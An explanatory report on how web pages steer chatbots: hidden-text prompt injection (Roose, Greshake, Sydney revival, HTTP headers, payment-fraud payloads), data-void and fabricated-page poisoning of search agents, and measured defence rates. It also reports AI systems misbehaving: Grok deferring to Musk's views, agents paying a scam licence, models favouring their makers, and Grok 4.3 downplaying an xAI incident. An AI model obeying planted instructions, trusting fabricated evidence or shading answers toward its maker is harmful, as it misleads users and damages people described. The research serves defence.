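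The surname episode supports the first part of this argument well. The Decoder attributes the antisemitic posts to Grok 3, and Grok 4 Heavy gave the surname five days later. Grok 4 had almost certainly finished its main training before the scandal, so if xAI's explanation is right, the name passed from one model to the next through published pages. The run that ended in "Palestine" is another example, since Grok was searching news sites for its own position. Its answer therefore depended partly on which of Grok's earlier remarks journalists had chosen to report.

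There is much less evidence for a self-reinforcing loop. Grok 4 Heavy picked up a name, but none of these reports describes it then behaving like the account that had used the name. A loop would also require coverage of the surname to make later answers worse, and xAI restricted the searches before anyone documented that. The searches for Musk's views don't support Branwen's argument, because Musk's posts about Gaza did not describe Grok.

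xAI nevertheless guarded against the effect. Its new rules covered the beliefs of "past Grok" as well as Musk's, and a Grok 4 prompt printed by Kröger and Barkett told the model to reject inappropriate earlier Grok output that it found on X or the web.

Branwen also expected the stories to influence later models through their training data. Grok's searches provide no evidence of this, but Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the general idea in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters, small by current standards, on varying amounts of text about how AI systems behave. Extra documents about misbehaving AI made the models misbehave notably more, while extra documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened both effects without removing them. The added documents were synthetic, so the experiment shows that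 text about AI can influence a model's behavior, but not that coverage of Sydney or "MechaHitler" has changed any commercial model.

### An ordinary prompt defect?

A more mundane explanation is that xAI wrote a careless prompt and corrected it within a week. In the Tildes forum discussion *Grok searches for Elon Musk's opinion on controversial questions*, a user called balooga suggested that Grok might have misread the instruction to represent all "stakeholders". The word presumably meant the parties to a dispute, but a model could take it to include xAI's owner. In the next line, xAI told Grok to assume that media opinions were biased but gave no such warning about X, which may have steered Grok towards posts there. xAI rewrote both passages, so it may have suspected the same thing.

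The prompt's wording probably contributed to these searches, but it doesn't fully explain them. The same instruction applied when Willison asked whom "one" should support, and Grok then gave both sides. The instruction also doesn't explain why Grok searched for its surname, since that question has no stakeholders. xAI promised to change the model as well as the prompt. A prompt extracted from a later version, *Grok 4.2*, still includes an instruction not to search for the beliefs of Musk, xAI or past Grok when a user wants its opinion on a contentious topic. Companies leave old lines in prompts, so this is weak evidence that the tendency survived. Grok's habit of searching the web for its opinions or identity most likely came from training, and the prompt at first allowed it and later restricted it.

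Willison thought there was a good chance that xAI had not intended Grok to look up Musk's opinions. However, the company's head of engineering, Igor Babuschkin, had acknowledged an earlier change to Grok's prompt aimed at sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. At the time of the July reports, xAI had not published a Grok 4 system card, the document in which developers usually describe a model's training and tests. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether training had rewarded agreement with Musk.

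Later xAI models do favour their maker in another way. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) tested 21 models from seven companies on 206 negative news stories about those companies and scored how favourably each model discussed them. On a scale from 0 for no bias towards a model's own company to 1 for total bias, xAI's models scored 0.15. The paper also found strong evidence of such bias in models from DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI, so the bias is not unique to a company with a famous owner. The researchers supplied the stories, which suggests that a model can favour its maker without first searching for the maker's opinion.

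One of the stories was a blog post about Grok consulting Musk's posts on Israel and Gaza. When asked whether the blog post was a reason to treat xAI differently, Grok 4.3 recommended no change and called the episode a "transient reasoning quirk" that xAI had fixed. Finke and Casper printed that reply because it was unusually favourable to the company, so it is not typical of Grok 4.3's replies about xAI.

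## Hidden text that tells a chatbot what to say about someone

Kevin Roose of the New York Times wrote about his conversation with Bing Chat in February 2023, and for months afterward readers sent him screenshots of other chatbots that turned hostile when his name came up. In 2024 he hid text on his own website to try to change what chatbots wrote about him, and he described the attempt in his Times article *How Do You Change a Chatbot's Mind?* (2024).

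Roose thought that later models had been trained on articles about Bing Chat and had learned to link his name with the chatbot's downfall. "In other words, they saw me as a threat," he wrote, in a passage that Longreads reprinted. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy compared Roose's situation to Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment about a powerful AI that tracks its enemies and punishes them. The comparison overstates the case, because a model that repeats the tone of old articles isn't tracking anyone.

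AI experts advised Roose to place favourable information about himself on websites that AI systems often use as sources. He also added coded instructions and white text, invisible to visitors, to his personal site, telling AI models to portray him well. According to The Decoder's *New York Times writer exposes how AI models can be fooled*, chatbots began praising him within days and left out the earlier negative coverage unless someone asked for it.

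To check whether chatbots were reading the hidden text, Roose included a false claim that he had won the Nobel Peace Prize for building orphanages on the moon. ChatGPT repeated the claim but called it humorous and untrue, so it had read the hidden text without treating all of it as fact. The Decoder thought ChatGPT might have presented a less absurd falsehood as true. That is plausible, but Roose's claim was too absurd to test it.

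In his hidden text, the request to portray him well was an indirect prompt injection, and the mention of the prize was planted evidence. ChatGPT's scepticism about the prize therefore does not show whether it obeyed the request.

### Training or search

The most hostile reply on record came from a version of Llama 3, which Meta released more than a year after the Bing Chat episode. When a user asked how it felt about Roose "these days", it replied with several bitter paragraphs ending in "I hate Kevin Roose." Meta's model had no connection to Microsoft's, so Roose's theory about training data is the most likely explanation. But this is one reply to one user, and the question prompted the model to express a feeling.

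Hidden white text could not have changed that model within days, because its weights were already fixed. Any quick improvement in how chatbots described Roose must have come from search, an unrelated update to the chatbots, or ordinary variation between answers.

The marker shows that search brought Roose's page to ChatGPT, but not that the hidden request caused the praise. He had no comparison, such as a similar journalist whose site stayed the same. He wrote that he couldn't rule out coincidence, although "the differences felt significant". Roose says on his current website that the experiment worked, "sort of".

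### How invisible text reaches a model

A web page arrives as HTML, a text file in which tags mark the headings, paragraphs and links. Style rules set the colour, size and position of each piece, and a browser applies them when it draws the page. The software that prepares pages for a language model usually keeps the words between the tags and ignores the styling, so white words on a white background, which a person wouldn't see, look the same to the model as any other text.

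Adrian Saxton, who runs a system of AI agents at home, tested this in September 2026 with a fake council page about bin collections (Saxton 2026, *Hidden prompts in web content*). He planted six instructions in the page, five of them invisible to a human visitor. The extractor discarded two, one in a code comment and one in an image description. The other four reached his agents as ordinary page text, including the visible one, which was a note to AI assistants. A person reading the page would have learned that the service cost £52, while the model also read a request to say it was free.

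All three of Saxton's set-ups gave the correct price, listed the four instructions as untrusted and followed none of them. He tested one page on one system, so the result doesn't generalise very far.

One remedy is to render the page as a browser would and delete any text a person couldn't see. This takes more computing than reading the HTML, and it would delete text that legitimate pages hide, such as collapsed menus and labels for blind users. It also doesn't remove a visible instruction at the bottom of a long page.

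Hidden text can also be in the HTTP headers, short lines of technical information that a server sends before the page and that browsers don't display. Some tools pass these headers to the model along with the page. In *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, Andrews (2026) examined 217 million web responses from September 2026 and found 7,959 sites with a header written for AI systems. Nearly all of these were harmless pointers to other files. Thirty sites sent injection attempts, and 22 of those were pranks.

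### From Bing Chat to ChatGPT search

Greshake and colleagues introduced the term indirect prompt injection in *Not What You've Signed Up For* in February 2023, a few weeks after Microsoft launched Bing Chat. They showed that text in a web page could make Bing Chat try to get a user to reveal their real name and pass it on through a link. In another demonstration, planted text got the chatbot to deny that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize. This is nearly the reverse of Roose's marker, except that here the chatbot went along with the planted text.

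Other people soon used the technique to try to change what chatbots said about them. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, hid a line on his academic web page in March 2023, and Bing Chat described him as an expert on time travel. Riedl later told Roose that "chatbots are highly suggestible".

That spring, Cristiano Giardina put up a web page, "Bring Sydney Back", containing a long prompt in text of zero size. Bing Chat could read whatever page was open in Microsoft's Edge browser, so opening Giardina's page there brought back the Sydney persona. The page stopped working in May, when its address was blocked. According to Wired, Giardina then put the same text into a document on Microsoft's own cloud service, and it worked again.

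By December 2024 the same problem affected ChatGPT's new search feature. The Guardian built a fake product page for a camera and asked ChatGPT whether the camera was worth buying. ChatGPT gave a positive but balanced answer when the page had no hidden text. When the page included a hidden instruction to review the camera favourably, the answer was entirely positive, even if the page also displayed bad reviews. Hidden fake reviews without any instruction also made the answer more favourable. A filter that removes only invisible text would miss the same reviews if they were visible.

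### How much of it is on the web

All of these cases were experiments or stunts, and for three years nobody knew how common such text was on ordinary websites. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, made one of the first large counts. It covered about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which came to 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites).

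The researchers searched every page for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as commands to disregard earlier instructions. Many matches were harmless, because tutorials and news articles quote the same phrases. Two reviewers checked the matches, partly in groups and partly one by one, and kept those that served as instructions to an AI system. Including a smaller search of two databases of internet servers, the researchers found about 15,300 instances on 11,700 pages.

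The two server databases can't be used to estimate how common injections are, because the researchers queried them for pages that already contained the phrases. Common Crawl had 12,075 instances on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000.

About 70% of the 15,300 instances were in places that browsers don't display, such as headers, code comments and the metadata that search engines read. Most of the rest were in the body of the page but hidden by its styling. The most common methods were matching the text's colour to its background, covering the text with something else and placing it outside the visible area. Only 236 instances were visible when the researchers loaded the pages in January 2026, and on some other pages the text was no longer there.

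These figures are a lower limit. The search would miss instructions in other languages, in images or in unusual wording, and it did not cover social media posts behind a login. A polite hidden paragraph like Roose's might contain none of the 3,963 phrases. A site can also send one page to a crawler and another to an AI agent. Andrews found 139 sites whose headers recorded whether the server had classified the visitor as an AI bot, which is the first step towards sending AI agents a different page.

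The hidden text tends to stay online. Khodayari and colleagues found copies of some of the pages from a year earlier in the Internet Archive, and about two-thirds of those copies already contained an injection. They also cite Google's finding, from its own search of Common Crawl, that malicious injections rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

### Who hides instructions, and why

Website operators placed about 81% of the Common Crawl instances. Another 18% were in material that outsiders had submitted for publication, such as job advertisements and marketplace listings, and about 2% were in comments and forum posts. But the comments matter more to someone like the roofer, because a rival can post one on a page the roofer doesn't control.

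More than half of the instances were meant to disrupt AI systems, usually by asking for random numbers or endless nonsense. About 4,100 were meant to stop AI systems from reusing content, and half of those concerned personal information such as profiles and biographies. A further 3,100 were meant to expose automated visitors, for instance by asking any AI that filled in a form to include a particular word. Some instances had more than one purpose. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes a similar judgement from Google, whose researchers mostly found individual site owners playing pranks or running experiments.

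About 1,500 instances of hidden text, on 139 hosts, were meant to manipulate the reputation of a person or thing. Most promoted a product or a website. Only 48 promoted a job candidate, and the paper has no category for text that attacks a named person. Such attacks may exist among the 2,600 instances whose purpose the researchers could not determine, or in wording that their search phrases missed. On this evidence, people who hide instructions about reputations mostly do so to improve their own.

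Hidden text is much more common in documents that an AI system is likely to judge. Search Engine Journal lists a May 2026 study that found hidden instructions in roughly 1% of 196,682 CVs. That is more than a thousand times the rate for web pages in Common Crawl, although the two studies probably counted different things. The journal also lists hidden text aimed at AI reviewers in research papers from 14 institutions, some of it asking for positive reviews only. Another case it lists is a US court filing from the summer of 2026 whose hidden instructions led to sanctions against the plaintiff.

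In February 2026 Microsoft found that 31 companies had also put hidden instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. The instructions were meant to plant the company's name in the memory that an assistant keeps about its user, so one click could influence later conversations even if the user didn't visit the company's site during them.

### How often models obey

To measure how well the text worked, Khodayari and colleagues took 100 different injections from their collection, each with the page it came from. They gave each page to 13 models in four formats and asked for a summary. A person read all 5,200 answers. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 of them, or 1.6%.

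The format of the input made more difference than the size of the model. Models complied with the hidden instructions in 3.9% of runs when they received plain text with all the tags removed, compared with 1.1% when they received the HTML. Small models given plain text complied most often, at 8%. The HTML probably lowered compliance because its tags show that an instruction was placed in an invisible element. But part of the apparent resistance came from long HTML files that overflowed the context windows of some models, which then failed to answer at all.

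Commercial models followed the injected instruction in 5 of 800 runs and pointed out the injection in about a quarter of them. In six runs, a model warned about the instruction but still followed it.

These rates are low partly because the attacks were crude. Just 54 templates accounted for 95% of the instances, and most were blunt orders of a kind that developers have trained models to recognise. The test also used a single task and no tools. Unlike the random numbers requested in the test, a warm description of a person is a normal summary, so neither the model nor the reader has an obvious sign that something went wrong. The low rates are therefore weak evidence that models would resist hidden text about people.

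### Payment fraud and a fake official site

In 2026 security companies also found hidden instructions meant to make agents spend money. Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten examples found on live websites. Their aims included financial fraud, destroying data and stealing the keys that give programs access to online services. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that one contained a complete PayPal transaction with directions for any agent able to make payments.

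Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two further campaigns and tests both on 26 models. In one, a fake documentation site presented a $3 licence as the routine way to fix a programming error. The company's test agent had a payment tool with no spending limit, but the money was not real. Four models paid, two from Meta's Llama family and two from Google's Gemini family. It is unclear whether any agent has paid outside the laboratory. SC Media reports that the scammer's cryptocurrency wallet had received some payments, but none for the small sum the site requested. The site also took cards, and card payments would not appear in the wallet.

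The other campaign, which is closer to the problem of judging a person, used a fake site that imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. The site contained hidden text instructing models to treat it as the authoritative source. Every model Zscaler tested rejected the fake when the real site was among the pages supplied. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake in a test that included other web pages, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only page supplied. The roofer may not have an official site, as a company usually does, so there may be nothing to contradict a page that claims to be the authoritative source about him.

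### Defences and their measured success rates

Developers defend against injections mainly by showing a model many of them during training and rewarding it for ignoring them. They also use filters, separate programs that scan the incoming text or watch what the agent does. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes unusually detailed measurements of both defences. It tests its browser agent with an automated attacker that tries and combines many techniques known to work, so these attacks should succeed more often than the cruder text on ordinary websites.

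Progress has been quick but uneven. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which an attack's chance of success rose steeply with the number of attempts. VentureBeat's figures for the next model, Opus 4.6, come from Anthropic's February 2026 system card. The Decoder took its figures for Opus 5 from that model's system card.

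| Model and test | Attempts | Attacks that succeeded | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude for Chrome (2025), browser | not given | 23.6% without safeguards, 11.2% with | Andrews |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 1 / 10 / 100 | 4.7% / 33.6% / 63% | The Decoder |
| Opus 4.6, coding | 200 | 0% without safeguards | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.6, operating a computer's screen | 1 | 17.8% without safeguards | VentureBeat |
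| Opus 4.6, operating a computer's screen | 200 | 78.6% without safeguards, 57.1% with | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan | 15 | 5.5% | The Decoder |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan | 15 | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| Opus 5, browser, 129 scenarios | not given | 0% | The Decoder |

The rows are not all comparable, because the tests used different tasks and numbers of attempts. The two Gray Swan results with 15 attempts are the fairest comparison, and the figure fell by more than half from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. Anthropic has released newer models since.

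Repeated attempts deserve attention because a web page can stay up for years. If each attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed at least once with probability

1 − (1 − 0.047)¹⁰ ≈ 38%

and a hundred attempts with probability above 99%. The measured figures of 33.6% and 63% are lower, which suggests that some test cases resist almost any number of tries. An attacker on the web gains little by leaving the same failed text in place. But someone who wants to change what a chatbot writes about the roofer can ask the chatbot about him, read the answer, revise the hidden text and try again, without the roofer ever finding out.

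Outside researchers have reported less encouraging results than Anthropic's browser score. In August 2026 a security researcher known as wunderwuzzi got Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to run an attacker's program after a request to summarise a website. *Defending Your Agents Against Adversarial Trajectory Guidance (And Other Gnarly Things)* (fatherlinux, 2026) reports that the attack worked 60% to 80% of the time. A second researcher reported a 60% success rate against Opus 5 with a related method. Each step in both attacks looked reasonable by itself, so training a model to spot suspicious orders was not enough.

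A user's prompt can also override a model's training to ignore instructions in web pages. Andrews tested three Claude models on pages with instructions in their headers, and by default none acted on them. When the user's prompt told the models to follow the site's directions, they did so in seven of nine runs. In December 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

Filters can also mistake harmless text for an attack. When Google scanned the web, it found so many false alarms, many in research papers, that separating them from real attacks was a large part of the work. Palo Alto Networks opens its report on hidden prompts with a notice warning AI agents not to follow the commands the report quotes. A filter that deleted every instruction to AI systems from web pages would delete that warning too.

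Another approach assumes that some injections will get through and limits what they can do. In Saxton's system, once an agent has read a web page, a separate program blocks it from writing files, sending messages or running commands for the rest of the task. The block doesn't depend on the model's judgement, so clever wording can't lift it. This is a strong defence against theft and sabotage, but it doesn't protect the person being described. If hidden text persuades a model that the roofer is dishonest, the harm comes from the answer itself, which an agent can give without any tools. None of the rates in the table measures that outcome specifically.

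### What an agent's own requests give away

Hidden text can also make a search about one person leak private details about the user. To read a web page, an agent sends the page's address to the server that hosts it. An attacker can hide an instruction to open an address on the attacker's server with private details added to it, such as the user's name or a line from an email. The server records the address, so the attacker gets the details even if the page is blank. In Greshake and colleagues' demonstration with Bing Chat, the user had to click a link, but an agent that opens pages on its own can send the details without a click.

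Researchers demonstrated a serious leak of this general kind, known as EchoLeak, in June 2025. According to Hive Security, an email that the user never opened caused Microsoft's Copilot assistant to send private files to an outside server. Such attempts seem to be rare on the open web. Khodayari and colleagues found 13 attempts to extract information, nine of which targeted only the system prompt.

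Saxton's block would stop an agent from emailing such details, but it still lets the agent read more pages, and a request for a page can also leak the details. An operator could prevent most of these leaks by letting the agent open only addresses that a search engine already lists, because an address made up to carry one user's data won't be in the index. Keeping private files and web pages in separate context windows would work even better, but the assistant then couldn't use the files to decide what to look up.

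Neither measure covers the search query. Amani and colleagues found that a chatbot takes many of the words in its queries from the conversation. If the homeowner has mentioned that she will be away for a month and needs the roof finished first, some of that may go to the search company along with the roofer's name, even if no one has planted an instruction.

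## False pages that a search agent takes as evidence

In February 2026 the BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain got chatbots to repeat an invented story without hiding any text or giving an AI system any instructions. He says in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory—by hacking AI* that he had heard this could be as easy as publishing a blog post, so he spent 20 minutes writing one for his personal website. The post ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. Germain put himself first, citing a nonexistent South Dakota championship, and filled the other places with invented reporters and a few real ones who had given permission.

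Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and the AI Overviews above Google's search results were all repeating the ranking, but Claude was not fooled. *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Germain's account, which adds that some answers noted the article might be a joke. After Germain inserted a line saying it was not satire, the chatbots seemed to take it more seriously for a while. This was one page on one topic, so Claude's better result could reflect caution, a different search engine or chance.

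The article was less than a day old, so these chatbots must have found it by searching, not in their training data as the title of Schneier's post suggests. Later pages could therefore correct the error. On 25 February an anonymous reader posted an answer from Grok under Schneier's post that called the article deliberately fake and mentioned the press coverage of the stunt. An anonymous comment is weak evidence, but the answer is what one would expect once accurate pages about the hoax existed. However, the subject of an ordinary false page can't count on national newspapers to debunk it.

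### Why one page can be enough

Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that the graph of search interest in Germain's topic was a flat line, which made the topic easy to dominate. Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd had described such data voids in ordinary search engines before chatbots could search the web. A search engine ranks whatever pages match the query, so if only one matches well, it comes first however poor it is.

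The roofer's name is also a data void, and a rival could mislead a model with a false page about him that contains no hidden instructions. A model can learn to ignore commands in web pages, but it has to use a page's statements to summarise it, and false statements about the roofer look the same as true ones.

### Fifty-six invented stories on the live web

Guerra and colleagues tested data voids on the real web. They assumed an attacker who could publish pages but couldn't alter the chatbot or the search engine. They also assumed that someone had already made the user curious, for instance by praising an invented supplement in a parents' forum, so that the user's question would contain the attacker's words.

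The researchers invented 56 harmless falsehoods, such as that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were always red, and published one page about each. After 25 days they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about each one in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone, which produced 504 answers.

The planted page appeared in 31% of the answers. This figure includes answers that only listed the page as a source and answers that warned about it, so it overstates how often the chatbots were fooled. In 109 answers, or 22% of the total, the chatbot passed on the page's content without a warning.

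The choice of website mattered most. Pages on a domain more than six years old appeared in 56% of answers, and pages on new sites that the researchers had submitted to Google appeared in 29%. Pages on new sites that nobody had submitted appeared in none of 135 answers. Writing style made no clear difference. The researchers put statistics, citations and an early summary in most of the pages because those features had predicted which pages ChatGPT cited in a preliminary test, but the pages without them did about as well.

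Falsehoods attached to recent news appeared in the chatbots' answers most often. Questions that presupposed a conspiracy elicited falsehoods least often, perhaps because their wording triggered the chatbots' safeguards, although Guerra and colleagues did not test that explanation. A falsehood about the Epstein files, which the press had covered heavily, appeared in only 11% of answers. That fits the idea that existing coverage of a topic helps keep falsehoods about it out of answers, but it is a single example.

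### When the false page is already in the results

These rates depend on both the search engine returning the page and the model using it. Chen and colleagues studied only the model's use of the pages, by assuming that the attacker's pages had already reached the results. They gave 13 models 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, each calling for a recommendation. For each question, they replaced between one and three of the ten search results with fabricated ones promoting a particular brand. The models could run further searches before answering, and an attack succeeded if the final answer recommended the brand.

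| What the attacker fabricated | Success, average of 13 models | Success on Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction hidden in a page | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| A false statement hidden in the same places | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| A false search snippet for a neutral page | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| One page that looks institutional | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Three pages that seem to agree independently | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| An institutional page, a review citing it, and a forum post citing both | 37.2% | 65.9% |

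Gemini 3 Flash was the most vulnerable model, recommending the planted brand 31.4% of the time over all six conditions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended it. The two kinds of hidden text, a command and a plain statement, differed only in wording. Gemini 3 Flash nearly always ignored the command but accepted the statement almost one time in five.

Chen and colleagues then varied the number of fabricated pages on Gemini 3 Flash. When the pages apparently came from different kinds of source, the attack succeeded 39% of the time with one page, 55% with two and 77% with three. Copies of a single institutional page made almost no difference. An attacker therefore gains more from apparent variety than from volume, and writing three pages takes little effort.

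Even when the chain of citations in the last row did not win a recommendation, the answer moved noticeably towards the attacker's claim in 15% of cases, as scored by another model. Asking the chatbot to check its own work would not reliably expose the problem. On the technology questions, models gave their own corrupted answers an average credibility score of 0.61 out of 1, while an outside model gave the same answers 0.30.

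Luo and Chen (2026), in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, found much higher success rates with a simpler method. They studied a commercial practice that Chinese state television had exposed in March 2026, in which marketing firms planted fake reviews and got an invented brand into chatbots' top recommendations within hours. They assumed an attacker who can get pages into the top ten search results but doesn't know which model will read them. For each of 225 real products, they saved ten genuine search results and replaced the brand's name with an invented one in the top three results, leaving the rest of each page unchanged.

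All 12 models recommended invented brands, at rates from 13% for Gemini 3 Flash to 74% for a small Mistral model, with an average of 43%. In a test on electronics, changing only the first result fooled the two most vulnerable models 27% of the time, while the same change further down the list had little effect. For more than half of the queries, the first result was a page that anyone can write, such as a forum or blog post.

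How well the models resisted depended largely on what they already knew about a market. They named the invented brand in answer to 82% of questions about restaurants but only 23% of questions about phones and computers. Luo and Chen had also asked the models for recommendations without any search results, and the models resisted best in the categories where they had agreed with each other.

Longer reasoning did not reliably protect models. With reasoning turned off, two small models' rates of being fooled fell by 18 and 9 percentage points. But when models noticed the invented brand and rejected it, their reasoning was about six times as long as when they were fooled, so a little reasoning about the evidence may be worse than none or a lot. Fooled models also invented support for the brand. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro described a fictitious maker of screen protectors as popular with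 reviewers or technical communities, a claim that appeared in none of the altered pages.

### Judging a page by its style

Luo and Chen compared three ways of altering the top three pages. Replacing a page with a review written entirely by a language model fooled the 12 models 78% of the time on average. Changing the brand name in a real page fooled them 38% of the time, and inserting a promotional paragraph into a real page fooled them 25% of the time. The inserted paragraph was weakest, probably because the rest of the page still named real brands.

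Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the only model that recommended the invented brand less often after reading synthetic reviews (24% of cases) than after reading real pages with the name changed (47%). Luo and Chen think the model probably filters out synthetic articles by their style, but they did not test this. Each figure is based on 75 products, but the gap is large.

If they are right, Sonnet discounts text that reads like machine-written marketing and trusts text that reads like an ordinary customer's post. This helps against mass-produced fakes, but style is at best a clue to how someone produced a page, and a weak guide to whether the page is true. Judging by style does not help when someone copies a real complaint about another builder and substitutes the roofer's name, and it would count against an honest roofer who had a chatbot write his website.

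Style may also help explain why Sonnet 4.6 did so differently in the two studies. It endorsed nothing in Chen and colleagues' test, where the attackers' pages were entirely fabricated and the model often flagged them as possibly coordinated. In Luo and Chen's main test, which used real pages and false names, it recommended the invented brand half the time. But Chen and colleagues also asked about high-stakes subjects and let the model search again, while Luo and Chen supplied a fixed set of pages and counted any mention of the invented brand in the answer.

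Gemini 3 Flash did the reverse, with the worst result in one study and the best in the other. Language accounts for some of this difference. Luo and Chen's main test was in Chinese, and in their smaller English test Gemini 3 Flash's rate rose by 38 points and Sonnet's fell by 20. A model's rank in either study is a poor guide to how readily it would take a false page about the roofer as evidence.

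### Adding a comment to a trusted page

An attacker doesn't need their own website to plant false evidence. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) studies agents that run many searches and write a long report with citations. Its threat model limits the attacker to what any member of the public can do, such as posting a comment on Reddit or editing a wiki. This is enough because different questions on the same topic often lead the agents to the same few pages. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for 11 product-comparison questions. An attacker can run similar searches, see which pages recur and comment on one of them.

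The researchers simulated this on three open-source agents by intercepting the search results, so that no false text reached the live web. They used 176 questions on 11 topics, including restaurants, investments and cancelling a subscription. For each topic, they added about 13 words to one page's search snippet to promote an invented business or product. The searches returned that page in 57% to 76% of runs, depending on the agent, and the final report named the invented business or product in 22% to 37% of all runs.

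The attack also worked when the agents read whole Reddit threads, with about 130 words added at the end. The added text made up less than 4% of what the agents typically retrieved, but they named the invented entity in 30% to 53% of the runs where they retrieved an altered thread. All three agents used GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, so these rates may not hold for current models.

Plausibility made a large difference. When a search returned the altered snippet, the agents named a fake roadside-assistance service in 45% to 100% of runs but a fake cryptocurrency in at most 30%. A comment that a local roofer left a job unfinished is at least as plausible as one recommending a breakdown service.

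Zhang and colleagues did not attack commercial agents because that would have required publishing false text. Commercial agents probably differ in their exposure, since user-written pages supplied 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research's reports and 0.4% in reports from OpenAI's equivalent. After an early draft of the study came out, moderators of online communities about medical supplements said people were already trying such attacks on their communities. The researchers then ran 460 questions adapted from such communities, and one of the open-source agents recommended a nonexistent compound in 10% of its reports.

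Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026), in *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, promoted real businesses. An attacking model edited one saved page that already mentioned the business, read the resulting ranking and revised its edits, up to 20 times. The business reached first place in 62 of 124 trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and the winning edits worked again in about 80% of fresh sessions. Plain statements that the business was the best generally did better than instructions to rank it first. The researchers kept the other search results fixed, which a real attacker could not do, but the experiment shows how much an attacker gains by seeing the ranking and trying again.

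### Countermeasures and their measured effect

In the experiment by Guerra and colleagues, asking sceptically, the easiest defence for a user, made little difference to how often the planted page came up. It came up in 28% of answers to sceptical questions and 31% of answers to neutral ones, a difference small enough to be chance. Sceptical questions did produce more warnings, so a user with no particular suspicion about the roofer is less likely to learn that the evidence is thin. Among answers that used the page's content, 41% carried a warning after a sceptical question and 16% after a neutral one.

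Operators can put a similar warning in the system prompt, but the results conflict. Chen and colleagues told three models to scrutinise sources and cross-check claims, and attack success rates fell on all three, from 17.4% to 6.1% in the best case. Luo and Chen told models to be careful with unfamiliar brands and to give weight to agreement between sources. The average success rate rose by 10.5 points, and the rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro rose by 44. The rate for Gemini 3 Flash fell by about 7 points in the first experiment and rose by at least 30 in the second.

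Luo and Chen think the warning made models focus on an unfamiliar name that they would otherwise have ignored. The warning's wording may also have backfired more directly, because three of the ten pages contained the same false name and so appeared to corroborate each other. An operator therefore can't assume that a sceptical prompt helps without testing it on the model in use.

Software can enforce corroboration more strictly. Luo and Chen tried a rule that allowed a recommendation only if the brand appeared in at least four of the ten pages. It removed the fake in 90% of cases but also removed 63% of legitimate recommendations. Another rule allowed only brands that the model could have named without searching, which defeats much of the purpose of searching. It removed the fake in about 95% of cases, along with 68% of legitimate recommendations.

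A gentler approach is to reorder the pages without discarding any. Luo and Chen put news organisations and official sites first, shops next and user-written pages last, which reduced the rate from 50.4% to 42.1% on six models with downloadable weights. Zhang and colleagues removed user-written sites altogether, which blocks comment attacks on those sites. The reports' average quality score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, but the researchers doubt that the score measures what is lost when customers' own accounts disappear.

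None of these studies measured the effect of source age by itself. A rule that favoured old domains would exclude a rival's new website, but such sites rarely reached the answers anyway unless someone had submitted them to a search engine. The most successful pages in the study by Guerra and colleagues were on the oldest domain, and a new comment on Reddit benefits from the whole site's standing. The comment's own date might be more informative than the domain's age.

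Looking for suspicious writing also failed. Zhang and colleagues tried three standard measures of how predictable a text is, which can expose the garbled strings of words used in some older attacks. The planted text was more fluent than real comments, so a filter based on these measures would have deleted the real ones first.

Search companies can act before a page reaches any model. According to eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*, Google updated its spam policy after Germain's investigation to explicitly include attempts to manipulate AI answers, though Google says this only clarified existing rules. *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (Southern, 2026) cites Cornell Tech research on why the policy is hard to enforce at the source.

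There are signs of progress against lists like Germain's, whose authors rank themselves first. *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* (Rijo, 2026) also reports that 83% of the AI answers that did use such a list left out the company that had ranked itself first. But these lists have a recognisable format, while a false complaint about the roofer would look like any other complaint.

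### From products to people

Most of this evidence concerns products and businesses. Germain's experiment is the clearest that used people's names, and it was flattering to its main subject. Clive Robinson, a commenter on Schneier's post, described asking free chatbots to rate technical experts and finding that they gave too much weight to retrieved text, but he gave no figures. None of the controlled studies planted a damaging claim about a real person, so the effect on people has to be inferred step by step. Planting one on the live web would be unethical, and Guerra and colleagues discarded even invented stories that might have hurt a reader.

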